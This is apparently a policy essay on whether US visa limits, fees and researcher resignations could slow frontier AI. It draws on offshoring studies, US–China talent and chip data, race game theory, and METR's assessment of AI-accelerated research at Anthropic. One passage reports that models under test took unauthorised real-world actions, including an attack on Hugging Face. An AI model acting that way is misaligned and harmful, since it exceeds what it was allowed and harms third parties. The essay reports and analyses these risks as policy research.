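The original $100,000 H-1B fee could apply to universities as well as companies. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) describes exemptions that depend on where the worker is and what visa the worker already holds, so a university that recruits a safety researcher from Europe could have to pay. The proposed $103,265 fee would apply only to petitions subject to the H-1B cap, and universities are exempt from the cap. It would therefore do less harm to academic safety research, while making it more expensive for companies to hire foreign graduates.

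A government that wanted to target frontier companies could charge them for every researcher they employ, whatever the person's nationality, and exempt small employers and universities. The charge would have to be tens of thousands of dollars a year per researcher, and possibly far more, to cut the companies' research labour by a tenth. A limit on the number of researchers each frontier company may employ would work even if the company would pay any price for more. But officials would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and companies could give the work to contractors or buy more computing power.

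## When one country keeps researchers out, does the work move abroad?

A company that can't get an American visa for a researcher may be able to hire the same person in Toronto or London, in which case the restriction moves the research instead of stopping it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from American multinationals in the 2000s, long before today's frontier AI.

### What companies did when visas ran out

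Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied 2,263 American companies with operations abroad. She used government visa records to find how many H-1B workers each company wanted and how many it got. She used confidential surveys by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistics agency, to find how many people each company employed in each foreign country.

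Glennon used two events that individual companies couldn't control, because a growing company may want more staff everywhere, which would make a simple comparison of companies with many and few visas misleading. In the first, the yearly cap on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers then increased their foreign employment by 27 per cent more than companies that had used none. The two groups had followed similar trends before the cut.

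The second event was the visa lottery in 2007 and 2008, when the government randomly selected which petitions to consider. The average company added 0.42 jobs abroad for every H-1B position it couldn't fill, while companies that already operated in at least 15 countries added 0.93.

China, India and Canada gained the most jobs. Most H-1B workers came from China and India, so companies could hire there directly, while Canada made it easier to bring in skilled foreigners. Glennon told Quartz, in *H-1B restrictions are pushing companies to offshore jobs*, that the new employee in Canada was often "likely to be the exact same person". Where companies already had foreign offices, the extra jobs were in research and development.

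If the United States refused visas to 100 AI researchers, employers that behaved like Glennon's average company would create 42 jobs abroad, and the other 58 jobs would disappear. Employers that behaved like her most international companies would create 93 jobs abroad. On the earlier estimate, a system that is three years away would arrive 12 to 17 days later if every frontier company lost 4 per cent of its researchers. If 42 per cent of the lost work continued abroad at full speed, the delay would shrink to between 7 and 10 days. At 93 per cent, it would be about one day.

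The people who would have filled the 58 missing jobs don't necessarily leave the field. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* (2025) describes a study by Brinatti and Guo of what happened when the United States began rejecting many more H-1B petitions in 2017. They estimate that every four rejections led to one more application for permanent residence in Canada. That would be 25 applications per 100 refusals, but we can't add them to the 42 jobs because some people may be in both counts.

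Glennon's figure of 0.42 probably understates displacement, because it leaves out jobs in countries that were new to the company and all hiring by foreign companies. If Google can't bring a researcher to California and the researcher joins a Chinese rival, that would count as a lost job, even though the research continues.

Her results are also hard to apply to AI. They cover research staff of every kind nearly twenty years ago, when no company was choosing between a laboratory in California and one in a country that can't legally buy the best chips. Google, which has research offices around the world, probably resembles the 0.93 group. A younger company might look more like the average, but one willing to pay tens of millions of dollars for a researcher can also afford to open an office for that person. Small companies have fewer options, and Glennon told the Senate Budget Committee that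 start-ups are more likely to fail when they can't hire immigrants.

### Why a job abroad may produce less research

Companies usually have good reasons for keeping researchers together. American multinationals did 85 per cent of their research and development spending at home in 2018, according to Glennon. Much of what researchers know isn't written down, so colleagues learn it by working alongside them. Several laboratories also cost more to equip than one, and secrets are harder to protect across them. Glennon cites earlier research that found immigrants are often less inventive when they work outside the United States.

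An AI researcher who is kept out of a country may lose less than a chemist would, because AI researchers can use a data centre from anywhere. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters use Google's models and chips. But someone who moves to a university or a small foreign company may lose access to both.

The table shows how much this matters for 100 refused researchers. The numbers of people in the first and third rows come from Glennon's estimates, but the other numbers are assumptions.

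| What happens | People still doing frontier research | Output of each, compared with the US | Equivalent researchers still at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average companies hire abroad | 42 | 70% | 29 |
| The same, and 30 more people join foreign rivals | 72 | 70%, or 50% at the rivals | 44 |
| Very international companies hire abroad | 93 | 90% | 84 |

Restrictions may also reduce the output of researchers who stay behind, since they lose colleagues. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, says in The Business Times' *归国者* ("The returnees") that nobody has found a better way to produce breakthroughs than gathering talented, open-minded people of different backgrounds in one place. If he is right, breaking up Silicon Valley would slow innovation worldwide, even if every researcher found another job. Ma sees that as a loss, but people who want AI to arrive later could welcome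 it.

The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because smaller teams waste less time coordinating. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate useful labour by raising staff numbers to the power of 0.7. By that formula, splitting one company's researchers equally between two companies gives 23 per cent more useful labour in total, but each company has only 62 per cent as much as the original. If the two companies keep their work secret, they will also duplicate many discoveries. The most capable model would probably arrive later, but two companies would be close to building it instead of one.

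### Where AI researchers train and work

China now employs more of the world's leading AI researchers than the United States does, at least among those who publish. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI conferences. It treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin.

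| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All authors who work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| All authors who work in China | 27% | 41% |
| All authors who took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Authors with Chinese first degrees who work in China | 57% | 69% |

These figures may understate the American lead in frontier research, because AI companies keep much of their best work secret. Google was the top institution in 2022 and Peking University the top in 2025, but the change could partly reflect what Google chooses to publish. Even so, nine of the ten universities that trained the most authors as undergraduates are Chinese, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

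China has grown its AI research workforce mainly by keeping its own graduates. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that few foreigners come. About 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees work in the United States for every one with an American first degree who works in China. That ratio doesn't count Chinese researchers who return home.

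Most Chinese researchers already established in America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 who had papers at NeurIPS 2019 and worked at American institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere.

More recent groups of Chinese researchers seem more likely to return. *归国者* cites an Economist analysis which found that, among Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees, 12 per cent had returned by 2019 and 28 per cent by 2025. Three recruitment firms told the Financial Times that they had moved more than 30 researchers from the United States to China in a year, compared with a handful the year before, according to VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*. Chinese companies have sent recruiters to California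 after layoffs, and some will match or beat Silicon Valley salaries (Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*).

The returnees are few but important. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. Yang Zhilin, one of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer.

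A visa restriction would mostly affect people who haven't moved yet, and their behaviour has changed more than that of people who have. VietNamNet reports a Tsinghua University official's estimate that about 20 per cent of its engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from 50 per cent before the pandemic. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the change to more good jobs in China and tighter American visa rules for Chinese graduate students. Nobody has separated the two causes, so we can't say how many people the visa rules alone have kept in China. But someone the United States turns away today has much better prospects at home than they would have had in 2007.

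### How much chips limit the people who move

Chinese companies can offer researchers good jobs, but they don't have enough computing power. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and since November 2026 they have also required licences for many overseas data centres that rent such chips to Chinese companies. Remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to think-tank estimates in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

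Even a company with an exceptional founder, such as Moonshot, depends heavily on chips. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A person who knows its operations said that data centres in China couldn't make up the shortfall.

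Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of how many researchers could replace the missing chips. If a company loses a quarter of its research compute, its progress slows by 12 per cent. To recover, it would need its researchers to work 27 per cent faster, or about 40 per cent more staff if each extra person adds less than the last. A few dozen returnees across a whole country would fall far short of that, unless they were exceptional.

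If researchers and chips are strong complements, extra staff help a company short of chips even less. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, 10 per cent more researchers raise output by 4.8 per cent at a company with the right balance of the two, but by only 1.9 per cent at a company with a quarter of the compute. At an elasticity of 1, both gain 4.9 per cent.

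Talented researchers can also find ways to use fewer chips. The Chinese developer Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), match models about three or four times larger. Chip restrictions make such ideas more valuable, so a researcher who can find them may matter more to a developer in Beijing than to one in California.

Chinese models may fall about nine months behind American ones, up from three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But the chip shortage may not last. The bank UBS expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, although those chips may still be too few or too slow. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship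 Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. A student turned away by America next year might finish a doctorate in China just as chips become easier to get.

Chip controls and visa limits also work against each other. A Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times warns that China's best engineers could leave if they can't get computing power. The AI company MiroMind had already arranged for some of its Chinese researchers to work in Japan and Singapore so it could use computers there. An American visa cap would keep such people out of the country with the most chips, so some would stay in China.

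None of this limits researchers who move to Canada or Britain, where an American company can give them the same chips and models they would have used in California. The main drawbacks for them are distance and time zones.

### Concentrating researchers in one country

Some people who want the option of slowing AI would have the United States admit more foreign researchers instead, so that it had a longer lead and could slow frontier research without a treaty.

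One version of the proposal combines extra visas with stricter security at AI companies. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as exporting it to that person's country. Officials could use this rule to require licences and background checks before immigrants from rival countries worked on frontier models. Immigrants who didn't qualify could take other technical jobs, but if that freed Americans to do frontier research, that research would still speed up.

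Sheehan and Zhuang say that about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates have historically stayed, so extra green cards might do more to attract new people than to keep those already there. Supporters of extra green cards point out that about 38,000 Chinese students graduate in science and engineering from American universities each year, while only about 8,400 employment-based green cards are available to people from China. That gap makes it look as if most Chinese talent goes home, despite the high stay rate among doctoral researchers.

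China could also stop its researchers from leaving. The AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then tried to buy it. Chinese officials investigated the deal and reportedly barred two of the company's leaders from leaving the country. *归国者* says that regulators objected to the loss of 40 key technical staff and their data.

The proposal's weakest assumption is that the country would choose to slow down. The Institute for Progress's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) sets out a detailed plan for attracting foreign researchers, which includes using more than 300,000 unclaimed green cards and recruiting from Chinese AI laboratories for defence work. The plan's stated aim is American dominance in AI. A government that adopted it for that reason would probably use its larger lead to stay ahead.

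For example, suppose that a policy of concentrating researchers in the United States causes a dangerous system to arrive in two and a half years instead of three, but gives the country a one-year lead. If the government uses the whole lead to slow down, the system arrives after three and a half years. If it never slows down, the system arrives six months earlier than it would have without the policy. The policy therefore delays the system on average only if the government is more than 50 per cent likely to use the lead.

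That threshold falls if time late in AI development is more useful than time early on. In the earlier example, safety researchers achieved three times as much per year in the second half of the work as in the first. If the policy loses half a year of early time and might gain a year of late time, it breaks even when the chance that the government will slow down is about 17 per cent. This is the best argument for concentration, but it depends on the country keeping its lead until late in development. If thieves copy the leading models, the country will have sped up AI and lost the ability to slow it on its own.

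### When displacement defeats a restriction

The effect of turning researchers away depends on how many continue frontier work elsewhere and how much they get done there. We can write the loss as:

research lost = N × (1 − mq)

Here N is the number of researchers refused, m is the share who continue frontier research abroad, and q is their average output relative to what it would have been in the United States. This calculation leaves out any effect on the colleagues they would have joined.

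Displacement cancels the slowdown when *mq* is close to 1. This is likely if a few rich companies employ most of the researchers and can give them the same chips and models in another country. If Canada and Britain adopted the same restriction, it would close some of the routes abroad, but not those to China and India.

Part of the slowdown remains if many researchers change fields, or if those who continue have worse access to colleagues and computing power. If 60 of 100 researchers continued at 60 per cent of their former output, the world would lose the equivalent of 64 researchers' work. A partial slowdown of this kind seems the most likely result of a general visa cut while China is short of chips.

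Displacement makes matters worse if research moves to less careful developers, even when the total amount of research falls. It can also increase the total, because *q* has no upper limit. Someone who would have been one of several thousand employees at Google might start a company at home and recruit hundreds of others. If one of the 100 did as much for frontier AI as 100 ordinary researchers, the restriction would have removed no research.

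## Does slowing careful developers leave the lead to less careful ones?

A restriction can put less careful developers in the lead even if no researcher moves abroad, because a developer that slows down may fall behind one that doesn't. AI companies use this argument to explain their own speed. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says that companies keep building AI they think could cause human extinction partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

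Suppose a dangerous system takes 30 units of work. A careful company completes 10 units a year and a reckless one completes 9, so the careful company would finish first, after three years. Now suppose a restriction that only the careful company obeys cuts its pace to 7 units a year. The average speed of the two companies falls by 16 per cent, but the reckless company builds the system only four months later than the careful one would have.

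The objection depends on three claims about the rivals:

- They are less careful.
- They are close enough behind to take the lead.
- They don't slow down in response.

If the leading developer's rivals are just as careful, it doesn't matter for safety who finishes first. If they are far behind, the leader can slow down and still finish first. If the rivals slow down too, the order needn't change.

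The extra risk is the drop in the leader's chance of being first, multiplied by the difference in risk between the two developers. Carlsmith's example of a race between two countries puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if the rival does. With the same figures for the two companies, a restriction that hands over the lead would add 10 percentage points. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the four months gained would offset only about 2 of those points.

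A milder restriction might lower the careful developer's chance of being first from 80 to 75 per cent, which would add half a point. At the same rate of safety work, a delay of about a month would make up for that. So the objection is strong against a measure that changes who finishes first, but it is weak if the measure slows the whole field and barely affects the order.

### When both sides would rather slow down

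People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither rushed. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. In his example, the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if neither country rushes, and a country that rushes alone raises its own risk by 40 percentage points.

Whether rushing is still tempting depends on how much each country minds the other winning. On a scale of value to one country, extinction is 0 and a future that country leads is 1. If neither side rushes, the future's value is halfway between 1 and the value of a future the rival leads. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning.

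| | Chance of survival | Value to you if a rival-led future is worth 0.5 | Value to you if it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 90% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Only you rush | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the rival rushes | 40% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both rush | 45% | 0.35 | 0.25 |

If a rival-led future is worth nothing to you, rushing is always better, and you are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth half as much as a future you lead, you should rush if the rival rushes and slow down if it slows down. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. With these numbers, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when a rival-led future is worth about 11 per cent of one you lead.

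In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If you value a future led by your rival half as much as one you lead, slowing down is the better choice when you think the rival is at least 46 per cent likely to slow down too. The threshold rises to 84 per cent if you value the rival's future a fifth as much as yours, and falls to 16 per cent if you value it nine-tenths as much. Carlsmith warns that a country can bring about the race it predicts by announcing that its rival will obviously cheat.

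He also points out that a second rushed project may add danger. If both countries finish their systems and the risks of failure are independent, the chance that both systems are safe is 50 per cent times 40 per cent, or 20 per cent. If the rival-led future is valued at 0.5, joining the race would be worth 0.15 to you and staying out 0.20, so you should slow down even if the rival doesn't.

Grace reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler game. A player loses 1 unit by building AI, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, and everyone loses 10 units in an extinction. If there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction when anyone builds, each player should copy the other. Below 45 per cent, each should build regardless of what the other does, and above 90 per cent, neither should ever build. Grace made up the payoffs, and a player who thinks extinction is much worse than losing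 a race would stop building at a far lower chance of extinction.

In both models, the players understand the danger. But a government that thinks loss of control isn't a real risk will rush anyway, and won't want an agreement to slow down.

Grace also argues that winning is useless to a developer that can't control what it has built. If the risk is 95 per cent for the careful side and 96 per cent for the reckless one, the careful side gains almost nothing by being first. It might do more good through safety research that the rival can use. In one of her models, the rival does no safety work but gets half the benefit of anything the careful side discovers. Unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The careful side's best choice is still to put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of being first. Grace claims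 only that these models are better than the intuition that one must always race, not that they are good.

### Whether the rivals are less careful

Most leading American AI companies were founded because someone believed the existing ones couldn't be trusted. Alberto writes in *The Singularity Paradox* that people founded xAI to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. These companies can't all be more careful than each other, so at least some are racing because they wrongly believe they are more careful than their rivals.

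Recent accidents don't clearly separate careful developers from less careful ones. Nolan reports that models being tested at both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world, including an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. Nothing as severe had happened at Anthropic, but Benton (2026) attributes that partly to luck in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

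Zarkesh, another former Anthropic researcher, thinks the company's distrust of its rivals is dangerous. In an open letter to former colleagues, Zarkesh says Anthropic keeps advancing frontier AI largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, and that this gives its staff a reason to assume the worst about OpenAI (IT之家, *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*).

The worry about China is partly about values. An authoritarian government that controlled superintelligence might keep power permanently, and Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that restraint could make this more likely. But that concern assumes someone can control the system. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. He also complains that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief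 executive, asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a slightly better model would bring military domination.

Whether both sides rush matters more than which side wins, even if China would be more reckless. In Carlsmith's example, rushing or not rushing changes the risk by at least 40 points, while who wins changes it by 10.

### How close the rivals are

Estimates of how far China lags behind the US in AI vary with the test and the month. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and said the gap was widening. An independent index showed the gap holding steady (The Decoder, *China is falling behind in the AI race*). In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models matched frontier models released four to seven months earlier,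 compared with six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). Epoch AI later estimated that China's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Test scores can make the gap between Chinese and US models look small or large. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that China trailed by 3 per cent, because DeepSeek scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4 (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). A month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's best public model scored 65 (Tom's Hardware). Neither difference converts directly into months, so the estimates made in months are more useful for deciding how long a leader can slow down without losing its lead. Most of those estimates fall between four and nine months.

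A developer with a seven-month lead can spend it on safety, or "burn" it, as Carlsmith puts it. If the developer works at half speed while its rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up after 14 months. In that time the leader does seven months' worth of capability work and gains seven months for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress but accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

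If the leader stopped completely, even rivals with far less computing power would have time to catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. With Epoch AI's faster estimate of sixfold progress a year, those times fall to about 15 months and 2.6 years. Progress might slow during a pause, though, particularly if rivals depend on the leader for ideas.

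Many people in the industry suspect that Chinese developers depend on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, although several of China's leading companies deny this. A company that learns mainly by copying can get close to the leader, but will have trouble overtaking a leader that has slowed down, because there is less to copy.

Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and they tended to think a bigger lead was always better. Qian argues that people who point to China's researchers, data and electricity often mistake resources for results. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Qian argues that even a real drain of talent to China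 would be too slow to change the frontier during a slowdown.

American companies are much closer to each other than to Chinese ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta all have models between Anthropic's and the best Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have pulled away from the rest. The index doesn't measure the gaps between American companies in months, but a careful company that slowed down alone would probably lose the lead to an American rival long before a Chinese one. Unlike a Chinese company, that rival is subject to American law, so a rule that covers every company in the country removes most of this problem. A visa cap covers all American employers, though not equally, so its effect on the order of developers would come mainly from foreign competition.

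### Whether rivals copy speed or restraint

When Amodei published his call for slower progress in September 2026, his rivals followed him in part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised, as Anthropic had, to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but committed to nothing specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

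Companies have copied restraint most readily when it barely delays them. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training to investigate their accidents, but OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Anthropic has since announced measures to slow work on its next model. These measures will be a better test of whether other companies follow.

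Governments were less receptive. President Trump opposed a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and American models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). A rival that sees an offer to slow down as a trick won't respond as the stag hunt predicts.

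China also has many developers that could compete for the lead. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Persuading one or two of the Chinese developers to slow down would achieve little without their government's involvement.

Some companies may not want to slow down at all. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he rejects the idea that everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If a rival holds back, a company that enjoys the race has a better chance of winning and perhaps an easier time hiring ambitious researchers. The frontier employees' open letter of July 2026 is more hopeful. It describes "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports, and calls for tools that would let everyone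 slow down together.

### The resignations of 2026

Researchers who refuse to work on frontier AI face the same objection within a single country. Those most worried about safety are the most likely to refuse, so their employers may replace them with people who worry less.

Several researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 despite this. In February, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, warned as he left that "the world is in peril" (Scripps News, *AI safety shake-up*). Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluator METR. Zarkesh left at about the same time, partly because of doubts that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

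Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew by far the most attention. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they must build the technology themselves because no one else will act responsibly (Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026).

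On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he rejects both the argument that America must build such AI before China does and each company's claim that it must build it before the others. He thinks no country or company is ready to build it safely.

### What a company loses when someone leaves

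When a researcher resigns, the company loses only the work missed while the post is empty and any shortfall in the replacement's work. Suppose the researcher would have stayed for three more years, the post is empty for six months, and the replacement then does 90 per cent as much work. The company loses three-quarters of a year of work instead of three years. The earlier formula for algorithmic progress suggests that this would set back a company with 2,000 researchers by little more than an hour.

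The replacement may come from another frontier company, which then has to fill a post of its own. The chain ends when someone joins from outside frontier AI, so the industry loses the difference in ability between the person who left it and the newcomer. That difference may be small for an ordinary engineer, but it could be large for one of the few people who choose the experiments well.

The researcher and the replacement may also differ in caution. Suppose that once in those three years, whoever holds the post notices a danger that everyone else has missed. A worried researcher gets it fixed 60 per cent of the time, and a less worried replacement 20 per cent. The resignation then raises the chance that the danger goes unfixed by 40 percentage points, and an hour's delay can't make up for that. But if managers ignore nearly all such warnings, the figures might be 5 and 3 per cent, and the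 researcher's caution does little good inside the company.

The effect of a departure also depends on the researcher's job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his employer lost work that brings the deadline closer. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses safety work, though the researcher may continue it elsewhere, as Benton plans to.

### Reasons to stay

Carlsmith set out the case for joining a frontier company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, almost a year before Bengio's appeal. He thinks AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might play an important part in that destruction. He joined the company anyway, to help decide how its Claude models should behave.

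Carlsmith's main reason is that some useful things are easier to do from inside a frontier company. Such a company can show the rest of the industry how to test for danger, publish credible evidence of what it finds and support regulation, all of which can also help bring about a slowdown. One person's work can do good even at a company that does harm overall, and he says he knows people for whom this is true.

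Staying also gives researchers information that outsiders lack, as Bengio acknowledges. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and his position gave the warning extra weight. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. The employees' letter also won the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic without anyone having to resign.

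Careful staff may be most valuable in an emergency. Carlsmith thinks there could come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or public safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so. Anthropic becomes less likely to drop out if the staff who would press for it have already left.

### Reasons to leave

Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He knows from his own career how easily people believe whatever lets them keep doing work they love. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who have accepted the race as inevitable and try only to make their own part of it safe. If each of them stays because the others will, the race continues even though many would prefer it to stop.

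Carlsmith lists several dangers of staying that support Bengio's case. Colleagues, salaries and shares can change what people believe. Employees may feel less free to criticise their company, and outsiders may take their presence as a sign that it is safe. Anthropic has also hired so much of the safety field's talent that a mistake common among its staff could affect the whole field.

People who leave can do useful work elsewhere. Benton thinks politicians won't restrain AI while the public can't see what happens inside the companies, and he hopes to show that independent checks are possible. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

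Resigning is also a more convincing signal than complaining, because the person who resigns gives up more. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left before his stock options vested and that his posts drew more than 100 million views. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk that the post had reached people far outside the AI world, but she gave more credit for the change in opinion to the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei named that attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors as his reasons for wanting to slow down. Coxon's resignation clearly increased the pressure on the companies, but it came when people were ready to listen, and later resignations may get less attention.

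The case for leaving is stronger for capability researchers, whose work mainly speeds up development, than for safety researchers. A safety researcher has good reason to stay if managers act on warnings and the work depends on access to unreleased models, but much less reason if outside evaluators get the same access.

### Leaving together

A company can easily replace one researcher, but it would struggle to replace hundreds at once, particularly if its rivals were hiring too. Researchers leaving together could therefore slow frontier AI development in a way that single resignations can't.

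But the walkout could also change who leads. If Coxon is right that people at Anthropic understand the stakes better than people at OpenAI, more of them might leave. Suppose 30 per cent of Anthropic's researchers left and only 5 per cent of OpenAI's. By the earlier formula, Anthropic's algorithmic progress would slow by 13 per cent and OpenAI's by 2 per cent. Over a year, Anthropic would lose about seven weeks of progress and OpenAI about one. If Anthropic is the more careful company, the walkout would help its less careful rival, and the objection would hold.

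Researchers could avoid this with a conditional pledge, in which each promises to leave only once a set share of researchers at every leading company has promised the same. Nobody would have to go first, and no single company would lose most of the people who leave. The July letter shows more than a thousand employees of rival companies can agree on a public statement, but asking the government to prepare for a slowdown is much easier than giving up a job. The pledge would also have to include researchers in China, or end before the American companies had used up their lead.

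## Do limits on human researchers still bind when AI does much of the research?

Visa caps, fees and walkouts reduce the number of researchers at frontier companies, but AI systems now do part of those researchers' work. If AI could do all of it, a company could lose most of its researchers and barely slow down. For now AI mostly assists researchers, so losing them would still slow a company down, but AI's share of the work is growing fast.

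### How much of the research AI does

The best evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, and data on its spending on AI agents and the efficiency of its training methods. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

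METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 times because it includes newer, unreleased models.

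METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI but, as Infobae reports, considers that figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't check these estimates. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that its conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that explaining the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as Chan and Huamani report. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), so the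 company doesn't seem to have been exaggerating.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and its progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But the speed-up may still be growing as AI takes on more of the work.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because respondents put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

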